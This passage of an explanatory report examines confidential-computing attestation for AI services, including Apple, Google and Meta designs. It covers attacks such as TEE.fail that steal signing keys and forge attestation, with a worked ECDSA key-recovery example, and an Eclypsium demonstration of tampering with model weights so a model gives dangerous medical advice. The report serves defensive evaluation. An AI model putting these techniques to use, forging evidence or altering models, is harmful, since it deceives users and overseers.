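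These defences have limits. The best public account of them is *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), by consultants at the security firm NCC Group. It examines Google's service, which uses relays run by Cloudflare and Fastly, and explains how timing can identify a user. If only one person requests a token and a single query arrives moments later, the query probably came from that person. Someone who regularly sends unusually large documents may also stand out. Google responds that so many people use the service at once that such matches are unreliable.

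Google and a relay company could also identify users by working together, for example under a court order. The letter itself contains the patient's name. The routing systems can't read the name, so an attacker can't use it to steer the request, but anyone who reads the letter learns who the patient is.

The hospital would gain less from non-targetability than the patient does. One phone's request can be hard to pick out among those of millions of similar phones. A hospital that rents a dedicated machine has already told the provider whose records will arrive there, so it has to rely more on the other checks.

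### Apple's move into Google's data centres

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 (Apple, 2026) that it would run some of its most demanding AI features on Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as Blackwell models. Apple's own servers continue to run alongside Google's, according to InfoQ (2026).

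Apple's devices still accept only server software that Apple has cryptographically approved, wherever the server is. But Apple no longer makes the hardware that produces the attestation evidence.

| What needs checking | Apple's own servers | Servers in Google's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Which software may run | Apple approves it | Apple approves it |
| Whether a server may receive the request | The user's device decides | The user's device decides |
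| The CPU's identity and isolation | Apple's chip | Intel TDX, with Google's Titan chip as a further root of trust |
| The accelerator's identity and firmware | Apple's chip | NVIDIA |
| The software beneath the virtual machine | Apple | An open-source system that Apple and Google built together |
| Which machines belong to the service | Apple's inspections and certificates | An append-only record that Apple keeps of Google's hardware |
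| Physical access to the building | Apple | Google |

Google's ordinary confidential machines leave clients with several of the problems described in earlier sections, and Apple has addressed some of them. Apple requires software attestation from at least two roots of trust, made by independent companies, for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over. An attacker with a stolen Intel attestation key would also need to defeat the second company's evidence. Apple has not specified which two roots cover each component. This omission matters most for the GPU, where NVIDIA is the obvious source of evidence but it is less clear who would provide the second.

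Apple also keeps the attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input. A bug in the program that reads incoming requests would therefore not immediately expose the keys, which makes it harder to steal them, as the attacks on attested TLS require.

Apple also treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base, even though TDX is supposed to protect against them. This is more cautious than usual, but it helps only if outsiders can examine those layers. Apple has promised to publish all binaries and to give researchers access to live servers in a research mode through its bug bounty programme.

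The service has launched. When NVIDIA announced the partnership, it said its GPUs were already in use. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reported on 6 July that some apps on iOS 26, then the current iPhone software, were already using Google's servers, and that Apple had added a message asking users for permission. However, Apple had called the summer a preview period in which the service would gradually gain its full set of protections. Apple did not list which protections would come late, so a patient who agreed to the message in July could not tell which were in force.

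Apple promised to update its security guide later in 2026. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, recorded a revised table of contents for the guide. None of the chapter titles mentions Google's cloud, and the chapter on the hardware root of trust still refers to custom-built server hardware. However, a chapter with a general title may cover the new servers.

The revised contents show that the service has become more complicated and now includes agents, which are programs that carry out a task in several steps and call on other servers. One chapter explains that servers check each other's attestations on behalf of the user's device. The phone therefore verifies the server it talks to and relies on that server's software to verify the next one, much as the hospital relies on a confidential virtual machine to check its GPU.

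### How Google's service verifies itself

Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes two kinds of hardware. AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines receive and route each request. The model runs on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in what Google calls a hardened platform, whose protection it describes as comparable to a typical TEE. Nobody can open a command line on these machines, and a Titan chip serves as the root of trust.

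The phone does less checking than an iPhone does. Anderson and colleagues describe the chain of trust:

1. Google builds a public key into the phone's software or its settings, and the phone encrypts its data so that only a system able to use the matching private key can read it.
2. Google's internal key store holds the private key. It will use the key only for a server that presents an authorisation token.
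3. Borg Prime, the system that manages all the tasks in Google's data centres, issues the token after checking the server's attestation report.
4. The later servers in the chain, including those that run the model, hold similar tokens and use them to identify themselves to each other.

Google supplies the reference values for these checks and keeps them internal. The phone trusts the result because it trusts the key. If Borg Prime issued a token to a server modified to copy each letter elsewhere, the phone would receive the same key as before and send the letter.

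Google's launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, promises that no one else can access user data, "not even Google". Anderson and colleagues, however, found strong protection only against a dishonest employee, because no one person controls Borg Prime, the key store and the TPUs. Data could still be exposed if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

They consider this unavoidable, since a chip's designer could build in a way to leak data, and computing on encrypted data is far too slow for a modern model. The argument is sound for the chip, but it doesn't justify making Google the verifier and the only source of the reference values as well. Apple also designs its own chips, yet its devices compare the server's measurements with a public log, so Apple couldn't run a modified release without leaving public evidence or subverting the hardware. Google's 2025 design allowed the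 company to modify a release entirely inside its own systems.

### What NCC Group could and couldn't examine

Google published a ledger to which it adds the hash of each application binary before that binary handles any requests. However, Anderson and colleagues found that using the ledger required access to Google's internal systems. In 2025, only Google and the auditors it admitted could check whether someone had compromised the service.

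Anderson and colleagues also found that the instructions for auditors didn't explain how to confirm that the keys used to sign approvals belonged to Google, so an auditor who followed them might accept an approval signed by anyone. It was also unclear whether the log covered all the settings files that affect security. The log identified groups of signing keys by joining three pieces of text with spaces and hashing the result. If the pieces can contain spaces, "alice bob" followed by "charlie" gives the same hash as "alice" followed by "bob charlie", because both become the same text before hashing. They thought the practical effect was minimal.

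Ten consultants spent 100 working days on the review. They made 11 formal findings and rated three as medium risk and none higher. The table lists some of the formal findings and other observations that bear on privacy or attestation.

| Problem | What it might allow | Google's response |
|---|---|---|
| Timing can link a token request to a query | Identifying a user when few others are active | Says the number of users hides the pattern; a further fix was in development |
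| The connection protocol doesn't check a complete record of its own messages | Various attacks, none of them demonstrated | Was designing a fix |
| No limit on attestation messages | Overloading the service, with no loss of privacy | Was working on fixes |
| An auditing tool repeated whatever text it received | Making a false program identifier look valid | Reports having fixed it |
| Staff could read a program's error messages after a crash | Exposing user data, if any reached those messages | Says its software removes such data automatically |

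A function in Google's open-source connection library confirms that each successful attestation result belongs to the current connection, but it also reports success when there are no successful results. Other code should prevent that situation. The consultants did not count this as a formal finding, but they called the function fragile and recommended that it fail instead. Anyone writing a verifier could make the same mistake with the claims missing from NVIDIA's results.

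The review left out two important parts, the AMD confidential computing platform and the phone apps. The consultants couldn't trigger a crash themselves to see whether user data leaked, so they watched over a shared screen as Google's staff did it. They checked more than 370 connections to other internal services, but only briefly. The rules for these connections wouldn't stop a malicious program, which could ignore them. Google acknowledges this and treats the rules as protection against accidents.

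### The promised inspection and the new memory

In 2025 Google promised to let outside experts inspect attestation evidence from both the phone and the server and confirm that it listed only approved programs. These checks would close the largest gap in the design.

By September 2026 Google had taken several steps in that direction. *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an updated technical description, a tamper-proof public record of the server software, and the results of an independent audit. Devices will also be able to check that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send anything. If the devices themselves check the software against the public record, Google's design will be much closer to Apple's. Pogorelec does not report that outside experts can inspect the evidence from live servers, so that promise remains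 at best partly fulfilled.

Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a memory for Private AI Compute that lasts between sessions and works across the user's devices. Until then, the service had erased everything at the end of each task. Google plans to store each user's information in an encrypted database and keep the keys only on that user's devices. When the model needs the information, the device opens an encrypted channel to a secure enclave. The enclave decrypts the data, answers the request, saves anything new and encrypts the database again.

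An intruder who copied the database while the memory was not in use would get only encrypted data, but the enclave can read the memory during a request. Under the old design, a compromised server could steal only the letter the patient had just sent. With memory, it might also obtain what the patient had told the assistant over several months. A mistake in the enclave's attestation would therefore do more harm than before.

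Memory may also make non-targetability harder to achieve. An anonymous token hides the user's identity, but the service must still find that user's database, and an attacker might use that lookup to track the user across sessions. Google would need to separate the lookup from the user's identity, and reviewers should check that it does. Apple's revised guide includes a chapter on private information retrieval, a technique for fetching a record without revealing which one, although Apple uses it for other purposes.

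In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* described the TPU 8tx, which Google pairs with AMD CPUs, as Google's first confidential TPU. For now, only Google can check the TPU. If Google lets customers rent it and gives them a report signed by the TPU, a hospital would have an alternative to NVIDIA's GPUs.

### Meta's service for WhatsApp

WhatsApp's encryption prevents Meta from reading messages, so Meta's servers ordinarily can't summarise them. Meta built Private Processing to offer features like summaries without giving up that protection. It runs models in AMD confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and anonymous credentials replace the login. The WhatsApp app checks the server's attestation report and compares the software's hash with a log kept by an outside company.

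Meta has less control over the evidence than Google had in 2025, because it relies on other manufacturers' chips and a log that it doesn't run. But Meta still writes both the server software and the app that checks that software.

The security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits have reviewed the service. Trail of Bits' most instructive findings concern things that the attestation report did not cover. The virtual machine read some of its settings after the hardware had taken the launch measurement. Someone who controlled the host could have used those settings to make an approved program load extra code without changing the measurement. Meta responded by restricting the settings that the machine accepts.

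The host also supplied tables describing the machine's hardware to the operating system, and the measurement didn't cover these either. A malicious host could have used them to add a false device with access to the virtual machine's memory. In another case, the check relied on the firmware to report its own patch level, so old and compromised firmware could have reported a current one. The remedy was to compare the reported level with the certificate that AMD issues for the chip's signing key. Meta fixed these problems.

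All of these are mistakes in how Meta used the hardware. An outsider who only compared hashes would not have found them, because the server would have been running the approved version listed in the log.

Trail of Bits also found that clients couldn't tell from the attestation report whether it was newly generated. Meta added to the report a value from the client's connection and, later, the server's public key. Sardar and his colleagues still considered the service open to relay attacks by someone who had stolen its private TLS key.

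### What developers can use

A hospital that wants to summarise thousands of records needs a service that its own software can call, because it can't simply send the records through its patients' phones.

Apple has begun to open its system to other companies. Scott (2026) reports in *Hedy AI Brings Apple (NASDAQ* that Hedy AI, a meeting assistant, lets iPhone users choose Private Cloud Compute to process their data. A hospital could adopt an app like this for its doctors and get Apple's checks without writing a verifier. The hospital would have to use Apple's model on Apple's terms, and the app's developer might still see the results.

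OpenPcc, the open design from June 2026 discussed earlier, adapts Apple's approach to machines that anyone can rent. It combines attestation with requests that the provider can't trace to a user. Because the software is open, a hospital's engineers can read the client that performs the checks, which is harder with a phone's built-in software. The working client shows that a small organisation can build such a system from existing parts. But the hospital would first need to make the client stricter about missing patches and unmeasured software.

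Several independent companies also sell confidential AI services. Of those already mentioned, Tinfoil has documented its reproducible builds, Phala has documented its container measurements, and Confidential AI has documented its key release. A hospital comparing the three should ask each company how it handles the other two areas.

The large AI companies have published more about this technology than they offer to customers. Anthropic's design guide with Pattern Labs and its design for a trusted loader are research, and a customer who sends a prompt to Claude can't use them to verify the server that answers. In 2024, OpenAI proposed that hardware makers extend confidential computing to AI accelerators. Both companies have offered some business customers agreements not to retain their prompts. Such an agreement gives the customer a legal claim if the company breaks it, but no evidence of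 what the server is running.

Microsoft does offer a product that clients can check, the confidential H100 machine on Azure. The hospital has to supply its own model and serving software, so in practice it has to use an openly available model. This option gives the hospital the most control over the software but leaves it with most of the work described in the previous sections.

| Service | Hardware that decrypts the data | Who checks the servers | Who supplies the software's reference values | What outsiders can inspect | What the client has to trust |
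|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, own data centres | Apple chips | The user's device | Apple, through a public log | Binaries within 90 days, some source code, a test environment | Apple's chips, inspections and device software |
| Apple, Google's cloud | Intel CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | The user's device | Apple | Binaries, open-source host software and research servers, some of it promised for later | Apple's approval, three companies' hardware, Google's buildings |
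| Google Private AI Compute | AMD CPUs and Google TPUs | Google's internal systems; devices too, under the plans of September 2026 | Google | A public record of software and summaries of audits | Google as a whole organisation |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs | The WhatsApp app | Meta, through an outside log | Logged hashes and two security reviews | Meta's app and server software, AMD and NVIDIA |
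| OpenPcc | Rented confidential machines, including Intel TDX | The client's own software | Whoever builds the software | The source code | The chip makers and whoever reviewed the code |
| Azure confidential H100 machine | AMD CPU and NVIDIA GPU | The client, or a verifier it chooses | The client, for its own software | Whatever the client decides to publish | AMD, NVIDIA and any Microsoft firmware in the virtual machine |

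## Allowing for attacks that leave the report valid

All the checks so far assume that the machine's signing keys are secret and its memory is protected. Researchers have defeated both protections on current server CPUs. If an attacker does the same, the hospital can follow every step correctly, receive valid reports, and still have its records exposed.

### What a thief can do with a signing key

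A machine that leaks its memory exposes only the records clients send to it. A stolen signing key can do much more damage, because its holder can use any computer to sign any number of reports about any software, even software that has never run in a TEE.

Suppose an attacker uses one Intel machine's provisioning certification key to certify an attestation key of their own, and then signs a false quote for an ordinary computer. Each of the hospital's checks succeeds:

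| What the hospital checks | Why the false quote passes |
|---|---|
| The certificates lead to Intel's root | Intel issued a genuine certificate for the stolen key |
| Intel's quoting enclave signed the quote | The attacker uses the stolen key to sign a false statement of the enclave's identity |
| The machine's patch level is current | The level comes from the stolen key's certificate |
| Debugging is off | The attacker writes zeros in that field |
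| The measurements match the reference values | The attacker copies the reference values |
| The nonce and the connection's public key are correct | The attacker copies the nonce and adds their own public key |

The attacker can't change the chip identifier in Intel's certificate, so the false quote always identifies the chip whose key was stolen. This matters for some of the remedies below.

### How TEE.fail took Intel's key

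In October 2025, researchers announced an attack that steals this key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they observed memory traffic with an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, and it works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

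The CPU encrypts data before sending it to memory, so the interposer records only encrypted values. The weakness is that the encryption repeats itself. In simplified notation, the value in memory is

C = E(K, address, data)

where K is a key that stays the same while the machine is running. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted values are identical. Imagine a program that stores each patient's test result at one address, as either "positive" or "negative". An observer can't decrypt the results but can sort them into two groups, and knowing one patient's result is enough to label both.

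Chuang and colleagues used this repetition to attack Intel's signing software. The software signs with ECDSA, which needs a new secret number for each signature. It processes this number in small pieces and reads an entry from a table in memory for each piece. The researchers could work out the secret number by recognising the encrypted entries.

One signature is then enough to reveal the private key, because a signature satisfies

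s = (h + r × d) / k

where d is the private key, k is the secret number, h comes from the hash of the document, and r and s are the public signature. Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to d = (s × k − h) / r.

In an example with small numbers, the private key d is 9, k is 5, h is 4 and r is 7, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The signature value s is then 18. An observer who knows k computes 18 × 5 − 4 = 86, which has remainder 17. The next step is to divide by 7, which is the same as multiplying by 10 because 7 × 10 = 70 has remainder 1. Multiplying 17 by 10 gives 170, which has remainder 9, the private key.

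The Intel machine had the status "UpToDate" at the time, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change how these CPUs encrypt memory. So the client can't protect itself by requiring the latest patches.

The attacker needs physical access to the server to fit the interposer, and control of the host's operating system kernel to steer the secret data into the part of the memory traffic that the interposer observes. According to a description quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), the attack itself takes three minutes. The company that runs the server has both kinds of access, whereas an intruder who broke in over the internet would lack physical access and a technician without administrator rights would lack control of the kernel.

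### What the attack showed about AMD and NVIDIA

The results differ between manufacturers:

| Hardware | What Chuang and colleagues achieved | What they did not show |
|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX and TDX | Took the provisioning key and signed false reports | – |
| AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Took a program's signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine | Theft of the key that signs AMD's reports |
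| NVIDIA's confidential GPUs | Passed attestation with a genuine report from another computer's GPU | Theft of a GPU's key, altered GPU firmware, or access to protected GPU memory |

Chuang and colleagues report using TEE.fail to extract attestation keys only from Intel machines, although Unmitigated Risk, a site that lists TEE flaws by date, says the attack extracted them from AMD machines too. *TEE Anchor* explains that Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them. AMD instead signs its reports on a separate security processor.

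The AMD result is still serious. The researchers extracted keys from OpenSSL, a common encryption library, while it ran code whose timing doesn't depend on the key. That precaution doesn't stop an attacker who compares encrypted values. Web servers often use the same library for their TLS keys, and a stolen TLS key makes the relay attacks described earlier possible.

Chuang and colleagues used a false TDX quote to defeat NVIDIA's attestation. They attacked a programming notebook host and a language model chat interface, both built on dstack, Phala's toolkit for running containers on TDX machines. The false quote described an approved virtual machine, and a client would trust that virtual machine to check its own GPU. The attackers then supplied a report from another computer's GPU and ran the AI workload without TEE protection.

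The protocol described earlier for tying both reports to the connection wouldn't have prevented this, because an attacker with Intel's key can sign a quote that contains the right hash.

SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying they also broke GPU attestation. That fairly describes the client's complete check, which depends on the CPU, but the researchers didn't test the GPU's own protections. This interposer also wouldn't fit an H100, whose memory shares a package with the processor. GPUs may still be vulnerable to other physical attacks. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* describes how a hobbyist used brief voltage disturbances to unlock disabled parts of an older NVIDIA mining GPU, although this didn't involve stealing an attestation key.

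### Battering RAM and WireTap

Researchers had published two related attacks a few weeks earlier, both on servers with the older DDR4 memory. One of them, WireTap, shares some authors with TEE.fail. It also observes memory traffic passively and builds a dictionary of encrypted values. TEE.fail extended the attack to DDR5.

Battering RAM is an active attack by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. Their interposer makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address that the CPU considers unprotected. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this let the researchers read and write any memory that SGX was protecting, and that either attack can be used against SGX attestation keys.

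An attacker who can write to protected memory could change a model's answers as well as read the records. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic, but the keys they extract let an attacker forge evidence afterwards.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel does not plan to issue a vulnerability number for WireTap or Battering RAM. It points to a 2021 publication where it wrote that this form of memory encryption gives limited confidentiality, and no protection against tampering or replay, when an attacker has physical access. Intel kept this position after TEE.fail. AMD plans no mitigations either, because its technical paper on SEV-SNP excludes physical attacks, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

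Chuang and colleagues reply that manufacturers design TEEs to rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many services use them so that their customers don't have to trust the operator.

Both sides agree on what the hardware can do. To their credit, the manufacturers published the exclusion in advance. But a standard attestation report doesn't show whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or someone's garage, so a client who has only the report can't tell whether the exclusion applies. How much this matters depends on who runs the machine.

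At a large cloud, the manufacturers' position is reasonable for most purposes. An employee would have to reach a particular server, open it unnoticed and control its host software. A large company can give those powers to different people, but the company as a whole has all of them, so the hospital can't rely on a TDX quote to protect it if the cloud's management decides to carry out the attack. Guards at the cloud's data centre also don't stop an attacker elsewhere from signing a false quote with a key from their own machine, though that attacker would still have to divert the hospital's connection.

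A small host may rent a few racks in another company's building, and the person who replaces its memory modules may also administer its servers. The TEE still protects the hospital from the host's other customers and from internet intruders. But the hospital has to rely largely on contracts, inspections and locked racks for protection from the host's own staff, as it would without a TEE. It should ask whether anyone can open a server alone.

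The researchers are clearly right about anonymous hosts. Some blockchain networks let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. Chuang and colleagues attacked BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. They showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of other users without detection. In Secret Network, every machine holds the same master key, so attacking one machine was enough to expose the whole network's confidential data. They didn't need Intel's attestation key for this. A hospital shouldn't send patient records to an anonymous host just because it has a valid attestation report.

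### Proving which machine it is

One remedy is to accept reports only from a list of chips known to be in secure buildings. This helps even if an attacker steals a key from a machine in someone's garage. The attacker can sign any measurements with that key, but only as a chip that isn't on the list.

Several schemes produce such evidence:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware it covers | Main limitation |
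|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider key (VLEK) | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | SEV-SNP | Shows the provider but not the individual chip |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Depends on the owner's honesty |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages machines | Intel, AMD and Arm | Depends on the organisation's physical security |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data-centre operator, with a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | Adds the TPM's flaws and delays |
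| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Registered machines | Registration is costly |

An endorsement in Intel's scheme is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) proposes a standard format for these endorsements so that a verifier can check them alongside the quote. The scheme is at an early stage. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced the first version of a tool that extracts machine identifiers from quotes and certificates, which is only the start of the process.

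*TEE Anchor* uses the same idea but puts the identifier in an ordinary certificate, so one method covers several manufacturers. Its prototype added about 5 milliseconds to verifying a TDX quote. The organisation can also withdraw the certificate as soon as it suspects a machine, without waiting for the manufacturer. The paper argues that the method also protects against relay attacks, but this assumes that nobody can steal a TLS key without physical access, and a bug in the server program could let an attacker do that.

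*Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, which combines evidence from the chip manufacturer with evidence from the operator. The virtual machine's report authenticates a key in a TPM on the same host, and the operator certifies that the TPM is in its data centre. A report from a physical TPM takes about 550 milliseconds, and one from a virtual TPM about 300. The delay is tolerable if the hospital attests once before sending a batch of records.

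All of these schemes have a problem when the hospital suspects the provider itself. If the provider compiles the list, the hospital learns only that the provider vouches for its own machine. The Proof of Cloud Alliance is more independent, because its members inspect machines and vote on additions to an append-only registry. Its evidence can include witnessed visits and tamper-evident radio tags. Someone might still open the machine after an inspection, so the hospital should ask how often the members repeat inspections.

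An attacker may also have stolen the key before the machine reached the data centre. In a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, Elod gives the example of a second-hand CPU whose previous owner extracted its key and kept it. Elod asked whether a new owner could issue fresh keys and then seal the machine, but had received no reply by November 2025. *TEE Anchor* suggests that operators reset the chip's key material when they install it, with a feature such as Intel's SGX Factory Reset. The hospital should ask whether its provider does this, particularly if the provider buys used equipment.

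These schemes identify the CPU. The GPU's certificate also identifies the individual GPU, so an owner could list each CPU with its GPUs. A client with such a list would notice if a report came from a GPU in another server.

### Changing how memory encryption works

A lasting solution would make the encrypted value change at every write, even when the data stays the same:

C = E(K, address, counter, data)

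Intel's older SGX for personal computers varied its encryption in this way, but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel dropped the feature on servers so that it could encrypt up to a terabyte. If varying the encryption required a 7-byte counter for each 64-byte block of memory, the counters for one terabyte of data would take up about 110 gigabytes. The CPU would also have to fetch the counters and stop an attacker from restoring old ones.

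Some current Intel processors have a cryptographic integrity mode that offers partial protection. In this mode, the CPU keeps a 29-bit check value with the data, according to Intel's description of its memory protection. Intel recommends the mode on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. It makes tampering harder, but identical data still produces identical encrypted values, so it doesn't prevent TEE.fail.

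*SecDDR* (2022) proposes giving each memory module its own certified key. The CPU would check the certificate and then authenticate its traffic with the module. It would also erase the memory at startup in case someone had swapped a module. The proposal mainly addresses tampering and replay, and an observer could still see when the CPU reads or writes. It would require new memory modules and new CPUs. Chuang and colleagues expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

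### Flaws that need no physical access

A provider, or an intruder who has taken over its host software, can also exploit flaws in the TEE without touching the machine. Three attacks published in 2025 show the range of such exploits.

In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash function to check microcode signatures (CVE-2024-56161). According to Unmitigated Risk, an attacker could load malicious microcode on a machine protected by SEV-SNP. Microcode is part of the trusted computing base, so malicious microcode could undermine everything the virtual machine relies on.

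*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Data Center Execution Assurance, cites the other two, TDXploit and Heracles. TDXploit introduced new ways to interrupt a TDX virtual machine after each instruction and observe its use of the CPU's cache (a small, fast memory). An attacker may be able to infer secrets from which instructions and data the program uses. Heracles is a chosen-plaintext attack on SEV-SNP, in which the attacker gets the machine to encrypt chosen data and compares the results with the encrypted secrets. On Zen 5 processors, AMD offers ciphertext hiding, which prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. It counters such attacks from software, but an interposer gets around it.

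Ordinary boot firmware has flaws too. In December 2026, manufacturers were still distributing updates for an 18-year-old flaw in UEFI, the type of firmware that starts most PCs and servers. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), attackers can use the flaw to bypass secure boot. The flaw is not in TDX or SEV-SNP, but confidential virtual machines often start from virtual UEFI firmware, so the hospital should ask whether its provider's version needs the fix.

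### How trust returns after a flaw

A patch can restore trust in an Intel or AMD machine because the machine's signing key depends on its patch level. Someone who stole a key from the old level can't use it to sign as a patched machine, so the key becomes useless once clients reject reports from the old level.

This doesn't work if the flaw exposed the secret from which the chip derives all its keys. The manufacturer then has to revoke the chip's certificates. It doesn't work for TEE.fail either, since an attacker who still has access to the machine can extract the new key.

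Revocation works only if someone knows which key the attacker has. A forged report looks normal, so a careful thief may go unnoticed for a long time. Once the owner finds out, it has to tell the manufacturer and wait for the revocation to take effect.

A dishonest provider has no reason to install a patch while its customers still accept the old version. The hospital's exposure therefore ends only when its own verifier starts to refuse that version. Suppose Intel discloses a TDX flaw and releases the fix on 10 March 2026. With Intel's usual publication times, the results would be:

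| The hospital's policy | When it stops accepting the unpatched machine |
|---|---|
| Fresh early data, no grace period | 10 March 2026 |
| Fresh early data, 30 days' grace | 9 April 2026 |
| Early data from the provider's stored copy, no grace period | Up to about 9 April 2026 |
| Standard data | About March 2027 |

The attacker may also have known about the flaw before March. No update can recover records that someone has already copied, so the hospital should log which records it sent to which machine, and the machine's patch level at the time. If a flaw emerges later, the hospital can then work out which patients to tell.

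### The Eclypsium demonstration

On 29 October 2026, the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration, carried out with NVIDIA, of how an attacker could alter a model by tampering with the computer it runs on. According to the Taiwanese news story *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the researchers changed a model's weights remotely. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium reported that such an attack takes less than a minute and that users wouldn't notice it.

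This research comes from a vendor, Eclypsium, which sells products that protect firmware and hardware, and NVIDIA announced a new security platform at about the same time. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. But the demonstration mainly shows what an attacker can do with privileged access and provides little evidence of how easily they could get it. Geller (2026) reports in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system and graphics drivers.

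According to an Eclypsium report quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a privileged component can change a model's weights or system prompt in memory after the server has verified and loaded the model. NVIDIA replied that strong memory access protections block this kind of attack.

Attestation alone would not have detected a change made after startup, because even a repeated attestation would give the same boot measurements. A confidential machine might still have prevented the attack, depending on where the attacker was:

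| What the attacker changes | What would happen on a properly configured confidential machine |
|---|---|
| The weights file, before the server loads it | The hash of the weights would differ, if the server measures them |
| The GPU driver or server program, before it starts | The CPU's measurements would differ, if they cover that software |
| The weights in memory, from the host | Memory isolation should block the change |
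| The weights in memory, from inside the virtual machine | The change could succeed, and the boot measurements would stay the same |

Attestation therefore helps indirectly against an attack from the host, by showing the hospital that memory isolation is on. A machine without a TEE would give the hospital no such evidence. The last case needs the defences inside the virtual machine described earlier, such as removing remote command lines and limiting which code can run. The server could also periodically rehash its weights, but an attacker with full control of the virtual machine could falsify the result.

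### What an observer can learn from encrypted traffic

Even if nobody breaks the TEE or steals a key, an observer can learn something from the size and timing of the hospital's messages. Encryption hides the words but usually not their total length. With TLS 1.3 and AES-GCM, for example, each message is normally 22 bytes longer than its contents.

Many chat services send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. If a server sent each word separately, "benign" would take 28 bytes and "malignant" 31, so an observer who expected one of the two could tell them apart without decrypting anything. Real services send tokens with other data around them, which would make the guess less certain. But a sequence of lengths gives the observer more information than a single length.

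The hospital doesn't need to see its summaries appear word by word, so the server can send each one as a single message, padded to a multiple of 1,024 bytes. Summaries of 1,300 and 1,900 bytes would then both become 2,048 bytes before encryption. The padding adds less than a kilobyte per summary. Padding the records sent to the server would similarly hide, at least roughly, which patients have long histories.

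Timing is harder to hide. A long record takes longer to process, and a request at three in the morning may reveal an emergency admission. The hospital could send non-urgent records in fixed-size batches each night, adding dummy records to fill them. The provider can also observe activity inside the machine, including the timing of some transfers to the GPU.

Researchers have also found leaks in the hardware that runs the models. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed by Unmitigated Risk, extracts model weights by observing encrypted memory. This matters more to the model's owner than to the hospital. GATEBLEED exploits how an AI accelerator switches off parts of itself to save power. Switching them back on takes time, so an observer can learn something about recent work from the delay. The attack targets accelerators built into CPUs, so it isn't evidence of the same leak in an H100.

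NC State University (2025) reports that GATEBLEED needs a hardware redesign, which would take years to reach new CPUs. Software defences are available sooner but slow the machine down or increase its power use. Giving the hospital a machine to itself reduces this risk, since other customers can't run programs there to measure the delays. But the provider still controls the host, so the hospital should send only the parts of each record that the summary needs.

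## Letting an outside inspector verify what an AI data centre runs

The hospital wants to know whether one rented machine will keep the hospital's records secret. A regulator, an auditor or a treaty partner may need to know about a whole data centre, for example whether a developer is training a model above an agreed size. The developer will not want to hand over its weights or customers' data. Attestation might satisfy both, because a program in a TEE can compute a result from secret inputs and sign the result without revealing the inputs.

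The inspector has less leverage than the hospital, which can withhold its records from a machine that fails its check. The inspector has nothing to withhold because the weights and data already belong to the operator, who can keep using a machine that fails the check or never responds to it. Failing the check therefore has consequences only if a law or treaty imposes them.

The data centre's operator owns the hardware, can work on it undisturbed for months, and may have a government behind it, so the inspector has to expect physical attacks. A hospital that uses a large cloud can rely on the provider's guards to prevent most of these. The hospital also needs to check only the machine that receives its records, whereas forbidden work could run on any chip, including one the inspector doesn't know exists.

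### Declarations and signed records

In early 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each run to show inspectors how it produced those weights. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

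Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the inspector's job into four questions:

- Did the declared work take place as the operator described it?
- Did that work follow the rules?
- Did the declared chips do any other large-scale work?
- Does the operator have large clusters that it hasn't declared?

An operator can cheat by getting past just one of these, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest answer.

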